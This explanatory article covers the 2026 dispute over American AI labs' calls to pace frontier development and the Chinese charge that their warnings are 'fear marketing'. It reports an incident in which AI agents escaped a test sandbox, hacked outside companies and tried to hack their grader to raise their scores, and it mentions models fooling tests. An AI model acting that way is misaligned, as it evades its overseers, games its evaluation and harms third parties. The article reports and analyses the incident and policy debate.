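# The Chinese "fear marketing" critique of American AI risk warnings, 2026

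## What did the American labs warn of in September 2026?

"Fear marketing" (恐惧营销 in Chinese) is the charge that a company advertises the danger of its own product to make it seem powerful, win customers or investors, or gain political influence. In September 2026 the chief executives of the leading American AI developers warned that AI was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe. Chinese officials, state media, analysts and technology writers soon accused the companies of fear marketing. Some said the companies wanted to write the industry's rules, and others said they wanted to hold China back. The critics included Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, a Beijing AI company that raised about $5 billion in the same week.

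The warning at the centre of the dispute came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), posted on September 12, he proposed that the whole industry slow down, offered a first step that Anthropic would take alone, and explained what he thought should be done about China.

### Terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The four American labs relevant here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis; and xAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. People in the industry often describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary.

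Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors. It worries people because it could shorten the time between generations of models, while human researchers still need just as long to check each one. Much of that checking concerns alignment, the effort to make a model's aims and behavior match what its developers intend. A very capable and badly misaligned system could lead to a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop it.

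The remaining terms come from the rivalry with China. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Zhipu and other Chinese companies release many of their models this way. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can copy some of its abilities cheaply. Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad. Here the term mainly refers to American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips, so limiting China's supply of chips also limits, to some degree, the models it can train.

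### July: the Hugging Face intrusion and the employees' letter

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, models that act through a computer over many steps, had escaped from a locked testing environment onto the open internet. They then hacked into at least two companies: Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for much of the field, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did all this on their own to try to score higher.

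Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident still alarmed people in the industry, because developers run such tests to learn what a model can do before they release it, and the tests are useful only if the model stays inside them. Amodei later stressed that no one had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their assignment, and that the agents had also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored them. He described the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He also linked to an investigation by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

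Tian Feng, who heads a Chinese research institute, raised a different worry in *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). Agents decide and act within milliseconds or seconds, Tian said, while a human security team needs minutes or even hours to work out what is happening, so a human supervisor may be too slow.

Altman had been a leading advocate of speed. According to Axios, he called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to harden itself against the new capabilities.

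On July 28, a week after the disclosure, employees of the frontier labs published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, they argued, capabilities may outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and society may then need a way to gain time. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone at once do not exist. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

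The request was modest. The signers wanted tools for slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they left open whether anyone should use them. The number of signers grew from 1,171 to the 1,324 that Willison (2026) recorded on August 2. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, several of Anthropic's founders and Amodei. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI wrote that AI might at some point speed up the development of frontier models so much that the world would need to pace it.

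Several signers added personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would give people time they badly need, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. Six weeks later, Amodei's plan began with a voluntary step of that kind.

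### A resignation, then the essay

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI on X of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reported that his post had 172 million views. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks as well as the benefits. The company also called on the industry to find lawful, verifiable ways of coordinating the release of powerful models, according to *Anthropic首席执行官撰文呼吁放缓前沿AI进展，马斯克赞同* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), a Chinese blogger's post that includes a long translation of the essay by Anthropic's chief executive.

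Amodei published his own proposal four days after the resignation. He began by writing that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He wrote that Anthropic had always looked for a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. It had kept informing the public about the dangers even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture (regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by keeping rivals out), so he knew these charges well before Beijing made them. But investing in safety no longer seemed enough to him, and he wrote that the growth of capabilities had to slow so that safety work could keep up.

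Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thought that recursive self-improvement, left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all". The second was the Hugging Face intrusion, which he refused to treat as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier lab to act as though the intrusion had happened to it.

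Amodei's forecast combines the two reasons. He imagined a swarm as misaligned as the one in July but more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm could grow further if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

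Critics and supporters both tend to shorten the warning, but Amodei called it "my worry" and wrote that a swarm "could" do these things, without predicting that one would. The scenario depends on capabilities continuing to improve at roughly the recent rate and on the labs failing to fix the behaviour seen in July. The period he gave runs from March to September 2027, so events up to December 2026 cannot settle whether he was right.

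### What he meant by slowing

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that progress would still seem fast.

People had been calling for a pause since 2023, but Amodei thought the earlier calls made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Amodei believed that if slowing down gave the labs "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment,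 they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

He listed four uses for the time. One was what he called operational excellence. He wrote that Anthropic had evidence that some of its recent alignment incidents came partly from poor filtering of broken training environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. The company and its suppliers had worked at this fairly diligently but not well enough, which he treated as a failure of execution rather than theory. He pointed to commercial aircraft as proof that a complicated, dangerous system can run millions of times without failing if its builders take the time. The other three uses were alignment research; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, where researchers still understand only a small part; and testing, which gets harder as models get better at fooling the tests.

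### The three steps

Amodei called his first step "embedded evaluators." Each frontier lab would give an outside team lasting, employee-level access so that it could check whether the lab followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both the training process and the finished model. He compared this to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to taking this step unilaterally and immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

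The evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's internal risk team, with exceptions for legal duties and the private information of customers and partners. They could publish their key findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could redact information such as security details, legally privileged material and commercially sensitive facts, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unflattering. If a redaction removed something important to the conclusions, the evaluators could say so publicly.

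Amodei conceded that admitting inspectors might sound like a small step, but argued that boring procedural measures are often the essential ones. He had a point, because a promise to go slower involves many judgment calls, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept it unless someone inside checks the details. But inspection does not itself slow anything down. Anthropic committed to admitting inspectors on September 12, while the two steps that would slow development depended on others.

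Amodei's next step was coordination among democracies, whose frontier labs would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He thought regulation covering every American frontier lab would work best, because it would apply to companies unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. He noted that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need government support. Once evaluators were working inside enough American labs, the rules could also become more precise and depend on detailed properties of a model or its training process.

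In Amodei's last step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. China would therefore face limits too, if its compliance could be verified. Amodei did not insist that the steps follow a strict order, and he expected some to be much harder than others. In November he followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation.

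### The passages on China

According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argued that the democracies could slow down on their own only by the size of the lead that American companies hold over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. He expected the Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". Even if the Chinese projects escaped those risks, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

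He also urged the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines for making them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, which lets a company use chips it could not import.

These demands fit into a plan for slowing down. If American labs are nine months ahead, they can give up at most nine months before a Chinese project catches up, but Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Either the lead has to grow, which is the purpose of chip controls, or China has to slow down too, which is the purpose of a global agreement. On this logic, the controls are part of the safety plan because each month added to the lead is another month American labs can use for safety work. The controls would also keep Chinese competitors behind, and Amodei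 said openly that he meant to preserve that advantage. He said coordinated pacing would give the labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A reader in Beijing could object to that stated aim without suspecting a hidden motive.

Anthropic also said in July that Chinese competitors were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*), and it urged tighter export controls. In a statement on open-weight models the same month, quoted by Willison, it called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Distillation lets a follower catch up with far less computing power, so stopping it lengthens the lead, as chip controls are meant to do. Anthropic has made the wider case in scenarios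 for 2028. In one, America fails to tighten China's access to computing power, Chinese firms catch up and even overtake, and authoritarian governments shape the norms for AI and use the best models for automated repression.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. A country can be ahead on benchmarks and behind in factories or robotics, and drones need minerals, engineers and supply chains as well as a good model. The objection applies to the plan as well as the rhetoric, because nobody can slow "by the size of the lead" without an agreed way to measure it.

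Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese state. That seems only half fair, because Amodei put the alignment risks of the Chinese projects first and military domination second, as what follows if they avoid those risks. He is more open to criticism for his phrase about American companies "carefully preventing" such risks, because he wrote the essay partly in response to an American company's agents breaking out of a test.

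### Who agreed, and to what

Musk and Altman backed the essay within hours, Murphy (2026) reported the same day in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Musk replied briefly that Amodei was right. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and that the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, writes that Hassabis had also backed the essay by that night, and counts Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters.

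This was an unusual degree of agreement for direct competitors, though all three had raised related ideas before. OpenAI had said in July that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on tools for pacing. Hassabis had publicly supported having the ability to slow down before the employees' letter appeared, and Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, cited him in her comment on the letter. In a July interview with *The Economist*, which 瓦砾村夫 quotes at length, Musk proposed that the leading labs meet every few weeks to talk only about safety and security. Under his plan, before a lab released a model far more intelligent than anything available, its competitors could test it and recommend a pause. Musk said he had proposed this to Hassabis by telephone.

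The labs made few firm commitments. On September 15 The Paper reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had proposed no specific limit on capabilities and had announced no plan to pause training or delay their next models. The clearest near-term action in the plan was using outside evaluators, which only Anthropic had pledged in the essay. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed the idea of slowing down without setting a timetable.

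Not everyone in the industry agreed, either. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that the labs train on, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay appeared, as Parekh notes. The harder problem for Amodei was the White House, since coordination among American labs needed government support. About a week before The Paper's report, President Trump told an interviewer that he was not at all worried about AI causing human extinction, but that he did worry the United States might fail to win in AI, which would leave it in a very bad position.

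## What did Chinese officials and state media answer?

Trump feared that the United States would lose its lead over China if it slowed down, but officials and state newspapers in Beijing thought Amodei wanted to slow China down and keep the American lead. In the first days after the essay, they objected more to that than to any marketing.

### One sentence from the Foreign Ministry

The clearest government reply came on September 14, two days after the essay, at the Foreign Ministry's regular press conference. Asked about the essay, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and benefit nobody. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, covers the exchange but does not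 give the exact wording of the question.

Guo speaks for the state. According to Shine, a Shanghai news site, his ministry set up its spokesperson system in 1983 and is the only Chinese government department that holds a press conference every working day. But much of the job is answering whatever reporters ask, so one sentence from a press conference shows little more than the government's attitude.

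It is also unclear which fear Guo meant. The agency's quotes from him do not name Amodei or Anthropic, or mention customers, investors or share prices. A later version of the story, Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), presents him as calling Amodei's dire warnings about China counterproductive. That is different from accusing a company of exaggerating the danger of its own product. Guo's use of "fearmongering" is therefore weak evidence that Beijing officially holds the fear-marketing theory.

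### The Commerce Ministry did not reply to the essay

Stan wrongly wrote that a second ministry, the Commerce Ministry, had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry's spokesperson made the remark on September 9, three days before Amodei published the essay.

On September 8, three American security agencies, including the FBI, issued an advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. When a reporter asked about the advisory, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called it further proof of American technological hegemony (Xinhua, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告*, 2026). Chen and Li (2026) reported the spokesperson's response the same night in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

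The mix-up probably began with a Global Times report on Amodei that included the ministry's older statement near the end. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarises that report, still connects the ministry's remark to distillation. Stan's version makes it seem that the ministry treated a blog post "as though it were White House policy". The Chinese government actually said much less about the essay that weekend and Monday.

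### The *Global Times*

The harshest language came from the *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Its editors keep to the Party line but write far more aggressively than diplomats, and the government can ignore their conclusions.

On September 13 the paper published a short commentary, *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), whose title accuses America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI. *Beijing Daily* reposted it that afternoon. Foreign news agencies called it an editorial and translated the key phrase as "Cold War playbook".

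The paper granted that AI had brought real dangers shared by all of humanity, including loss of control. It said that under Amodei's plan, the United States would first choke off technology to widen the gap with China, then offer conditional talks about slowing down together. It listed three measures against China: a ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on distillation, and protection of model weights against theft and leaks. It concluded that the plan's real purpose was to contain Chinese AI, preserve Washington's dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. It likened the plan to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that excludes China.

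A longer news report followed, which *People's Daily* republished on its website on September 14. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports twelve mentions of China in the essay and includes interviews with three people: Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy; Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei; and Xiao Qian, vice dean of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University. None of them spoke as an official. The republication shows that the Party's main newspaper was willing to spread their views, but not that it had adopted them. The *Global Times* published its own investigation of the subject on September 18.

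### Yuyuan Tantian's conditions

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, had voiced this suspicion before the essay appeared. On August 30 it set out terms for the AI talks that Washington and Beijing were preparing. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account wanted the United States to prove that its companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion, and it accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. Thorbecke (2026) recounts in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the account also warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

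Foreign journalists read the account for hints of what Beijing wants, and Bloomberg presented the post as China laying out its conditions. The account is semi-official at most, so someone can use it to raise a demand that the ministries can later drop without embarrassment.

Amodei's September 12 offer of embedded evaluators comes close to meeting one of Yuyuan Tantian's demands, for disclosure and auditing, although one company's promise is not evidence about American rules. The *Global Times* commentary did not mention the offer.

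### Three charges that run together

The *Global Times* news report mixes three accusations, and they need different evidence.

One accusation is that technology companies benefit from fear of AI. Liu said they have strong short-term incentives to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is, because a company regarded as "strategic infrastructure" gets a higher valuation. Another accusation is that a slowdown would let the leading companies lock in their advantage through the rules. The paper relied largely on Americans to support this, such as the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making the case to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. The remaining accusation is that the safety argument serves to hold China back.

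The paper also quoted an article in *The Atlantic* that described sceptics who see Amodei's essay as "an elaborate marketing pitch". ChinaTechNews's summary of the report made it seem that the magazine itself was making the accusation.

Either the sales charge or the containment charge could be true without the other. If Amodei were exaggerating the danger to impress investors, there would be little reason to slow down. The containment charge doesn't depend on exaggeration, because someone who sincerely believed that the next few years of AI could decide who dominates the world would have especially strong reason to keep chips from a rival. Proof of Amodei's sincerity would therefore not refute the containment charge. The *Global Times* commentary is hard to reconcile with the sales charge, since it agrees that the risk of losing control is real.

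### The case that safety serves containment

Chinese state media had been making this case all summer, citing US government actions. In July, Hu Dingkun wrote in *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, that Washington was keeping other countries away from frontier models in the name of "safety". *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？* (Hu Dingkun, 2026) cited the US Commerce Department's decision on June 12 to put export controls on two Anthropic models, which for a time barred all foreign institutions and nationals from using them. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" whom the government had vetted.

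A month later, CCTV News' *美国筑起AI墙* (2026) described a routine in which American officials label a Chinese industry a security threat, blacklist its companies and then add restrictions. Its example was Unitree, a Chinese robot maker. One week after Nvidia announced a joint robot design with Unitree, the Pentagon put the company on a list of firms with military ties, partly because a Chinese ministry had recognised it as a promising specialised business. CCTV argued that if that is enough to make a company a security threat, any firm that might catch up can be labelled one.

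China's leaders express the same suspicion more politely. Thorbecke quotes Xi Jinping, who in July asked the world to keep AI "always under human control" while opposing "overstretching the national security concept". In an essay published the day after Amodei's, the minister of state security accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder other countries' innovation.

So by September a reader in Beijing had good reason to ask how an American safety proposal would set China back. Amodei himself wrote that his measures, if executed well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, the period in which he expected AI to matter most geopolitically. Xiang told the *Global Times* that this contradicts Amodei's admission that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation.

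This isn't quite a contradiction, because during the Cold War the United States and its allies jointly embargoed technology to the Soviet bloc while Washington signed arms-control treaties with Moscow. The playbook the newspaper had in mind therefore also included agreements. But those two sides had roughly comparable arsenals when they negotiated, whereas Amodei proposed to negotiate after the gap had widened.

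### Chips, distillation and stolen weights

The measures that the *Global Times* listed differ a good deal when taken one at a time.

The chip controls fit the charge best. They do nothing to make a Chinese model safer, and they give American labs more room to slow down by slowing China's progress. Suppose American labs lead by nine months and drop to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month and lasts eighteen months. If chip controls also cut Chinese speed to three quarters, the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month and lasts three years. (A lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (*c* − *u*) months, where *c* and *u* are Chinese and American speed as fractions of today's.) The speeds are invented, but in this example half of the time gained for safety comes from holding China back.

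If the Americans don't actually slow down, China will still face the controls but get no safety benefit. In September the controls were already policy, and Amodei wanted to continue and tighten them, but no lab had announced a limit on its own progress.

The Commerce Ministry calls distillation "a common practice for mutual learning among AI models" and accuses Washington of a double standard on the grounds that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The parallel is weak because, by the ministry's own account, China's open-source models are open to companies everywhere, including American ones, whereas the dispute over Claude and ChatGPT is about copying without permission. The ministry's two defenses, that the accusation is groundless and that the practice is normal,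 are also in tension.

Some American companies shared part of this worry. In July more than twenty technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate techniques with misappropriation, and CCTV News reported that Google and OpenAI joined them within days. Xiao argues that Anthropic also has a commercial motive, because Chinese open-source models compete with it on cost and performance, and restricting their developers' access to American models protects its business. Amodei could want the crackdown for safety, national advantage and revenue at once, and we can't tell from his support which matters most to him.

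Protecting model weights from hackers hardly belongs on the list. It deprives China of nothing it had a claim to, and a stolen model could end up with people who remove its safeguards.

The claim that Amodei wanted to shut China out of AI governance is wrong as stated. Amodei made coordination with authoritarian governments one of his three steps and wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". He offered China a role, but on poor terms. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the difficulty to Castillo and Chan, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its computing power.

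On the day Guo spoke, Trump called the push for a government slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, the Associated Press reported. He would probably have welcomed an essay written to preserve American dominance. Amodei may still want an American lead, but Trump's anger is evidence against the idea that the safety argument was merely a cover for that goal. Someone interested only in containing China could also have asked for the chip controls and left out the limits on American labs.

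### A slowdown on one side only

The *Global Times* commentary argued that the plan would fail to achieve its own goals, because China supplies too much of the world's AI to be left out and splitting the industry in two would raise the risk of losing control. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported this argument in English, along with Amodei's remark to CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

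If the United States slows down alone, the race resumes once China catches up, and by then both sides will have more dangerous models than they have today. The controls that extend the American lead also give China a reason to build its own chips and to distrust foreign inspectors, whom any later agreement would need.

Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. In his column *美方是真急了，拿出要在AI领域“拼命”的那股邪劲*, Hu Xijin (2026), the former editor of the *Global Times*, described a Washington think tank's recent advice that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres if China seemed likely to reach AGI first. He took the advice as evidence of American desperation. A strategist in Beijing who applied the think tank's reasoning would find an unbridgeable American lead just as intolerable.

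Anthropic had already conceded part of the point. In an earlier report, which researchers at Fudan University analysed, the company said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint, verifiable one. The Fudan analysis concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part. Peter Salib (2026), writing in *Lawfare* in October, thinks that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. He still wants Washington to threaten trade restrictions to obtain a mutual agreement, as he explains in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Such restrictions could support a slowdown if China knew the conditions for lifting them.

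Amodei defends the one-sided phase as a temporary step. He argues that even one extra year for alignment work would be worth having, and that talks could continue in the meantime. This seems right if the phase is short, but doubtful if it lasts three to five years. The instability argument also counts against Beijing, since a one-sided slowdown stays one-sided only while China declines to join. Neither Guo's reply nor the *Global Times* commentary offered a Chinese slowdown in return for chips.

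### Before the essay named China

A few days earlier, the same newspaper had treated the danger quite differently. On September 10, Guangming Online, the website of another Party newspaper, carried a *Global Times* report headlined "U.S. Researcher Issues 'Doomsday Warning'". *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates its opening. The report relayed an Axios story in which three Anthropic researchers warned that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade, and it noted that they did not consider the threat imminent. The translated passage contains no accusation of hype and no suggestion that the researchers were helping Anthropic's sales.

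One report is weak evidence of a change across the whole press, and its tone might have changed for other reasons. Coxon had resigned from the company Amodei runs and criticized it publicly, which made his warning harder to dismiss as advertising than Amodei's and more appealing for a Chinese editor to print. The report also summarized a foreign news story, which calls for a more neutral style than commentary does.

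Hostile pieces were already appearing when Americans made China the subject, so the date alone explains little. In his September 9 column, Hu Xijin was answering the distillation advisory, which named six Chinese companies including Zhipu, and Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had said that nothing else would matter if China got ahead in AI. Three days later, Amodei sided with Bessent and asked for action against distillation, which linked the researchers' warning to two positions that Chinese commentators were already attacking.

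Some Chinese journalists continued to take the warning seriously. On September 15, after the dispute over the essay had begun, The Paper published Tian Feng's concern about human supervision.

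## How could fear sell AI, and does the timing fit?

In early June, three months before Amodei's essay, Chinese technology writers were already accusing Anthropic of using fear to sell AI. They had borrowed the accusation from Americans, and its best-known wording came from Anthropic's closest competitor.

### Where the phrase came from

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Sacks was complaining about state regulation, but the criticism shifted to marketing in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and was too dangerous to release to the public. In response,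 the BBC article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026) argued that AI companies build a technology they fear and sell it anyway. A cybersecurity blogger, Black & White Path, also criticized OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber in *How AI Safety Model Hype Turns Anxiety Into Business*, and accused both companies of creating artificial scarcity while publishing little performance data.

Sam Altman, a rival of Anthropic, seems to have supplied the phrase. Fudan University's analysis quotes him calling Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and likening it to playing up a danger before selling the remedy. *一边冲刺万亿美元IPO，一边高喊AI失控，Anthropic的目的是什么？* (2026), a June 6 column on the business site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), attributes the Chinese equivalent, 基于恐惧的营销策略 ("a marketing strategy based on fear"), to unnamed observers. That wording closely follows Altman's English, and 恐惧营销 shortens it to four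 characters, so the Chinese term is probably a translation of his criticism.

In December 无限研究所 (2026) published *十年仇怨与一生的死敌*, a history of the lasting rivalry between Altman and Amodei, on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu). According to it, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, a co-founder of Anthropic, of using panic about human extinction to build regulatory barriers, and of selling expensive technology to the rich and to big companies. But Altman had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down in September, and Chinese writers then made the same accusation against him.

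### From the June filing to the "game of chicken"

The June articles were about *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 4 report in which Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement and argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. On June 1, the company had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO). Fiegerman (2026) reported in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* that it had just raised the money at a valuation of $965 billion.

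The TMTPost columnist, who writes as 影子备忘录, compared this to the best student in the class proposing a week without revision just before the final exam. The columnist argued that an IPO is a storytelling session about what a company is worth, and that the report told investors, in the most alarming way possible, what AI can do and how far it can go. Anthropic had supported its warning with internal figures showing that, by May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, and that its success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks had risen 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. Figures that worry a safety researcher can also give a fund manager a reason to buy.

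The columnist did not think the timing settled the matter, though. Anthropic had talked about safety since its founding, and it sells mainly to businesses, so a reputation for caution helps it at any time. The article also cited Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who pointed out that a lab contains salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers who are sincerely worried. The columnist concluded that the marketing and the worry can both be real.

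TMTPost (钛媒体) was harsher on June 12 in *Anthropic“狼来了”*, whose title alludes to the boy who cried wolf. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model so far, on June 9, so the filing, the warning and the launch all came within ten days. Chen Dan, who wrote the article, noted that OpenAI had made similar moves at almost the same time. On June 8 it called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, and announced a confidential filing of its own. Chen described a prisoner's dilemma in which neither company dares to stop while the other continues. If that is right, the marketing theory isn't needed to explain those ten days, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to stop, but would not stop alone, would have acted the same way.

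*谁说文科生没用？* by 字母榜 (2026), published the same day, gives a milder account. It argues that AI companies also sell an interpretation of the future before they list, because the gaps between rival models are narrowing and ordinary financial statements cannot show what a company will earn in ten or twenty years. A good story cannot replace results, but it affects how patient investors are with losses.

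After Amodei's essay, the argument spread and split. In *虽然AI越用越笨，但硅谷已经在劝它放过全人类了*, a TMTPost article of September 15, Hayward (2026) explained that a warning can work as an endorsement because the public easily takes "more dangerous" to mean "stronger". Hayward granted that the accidents and worries might be real, but thought the sequence of disclosures, resignation and essays still looked like a reality show. Four days later, 爱范儿's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026) relayed claims by an American blogger, Kevin Bass, that the same circle of people raises the alarm and then receives the budgets and authority for dealing with it. Bass's allegation is about who funds safety work, and even if true, it would be stronger evidence about the independence of outside evaluators than about sales of Claude.

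The most original version was *AGI的胆小者游戏* (2026), or "AGI's game of chicken", by the blogger 唐二僧, which 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reposted on September 16. The blogger guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI were running out of money and wanted governments to make them stop, which is nearly the opposite of advertising.

### What each step of the argument predicts

Put together, these writers describe a mechanism with several steps, and each can fail separately.

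1. *Danger implies power.* A model that could take over the internet must be very capable. If so, people who hear the warning should come away thinking better of the product.
2. *Power attracts customers and investors.* Companies that warn more should sell more, or sell shares at a higher price, than their products and revenue would otherwise explain.
3. *Power attracts governments.* Warnings should bring a company contracts, access and influence over policy.
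4. *Caution excuses disappointment.* When growth slows, or a model stays off the market, the company should give safety as the reason.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute connects AI executives' talk of danger to spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt, a sales tactic that got its name in the 1970s. In its classic form, the tactic made buyers nervous about a competitor's product, so it doesn't by itself explain why a company would frighten people about its own.

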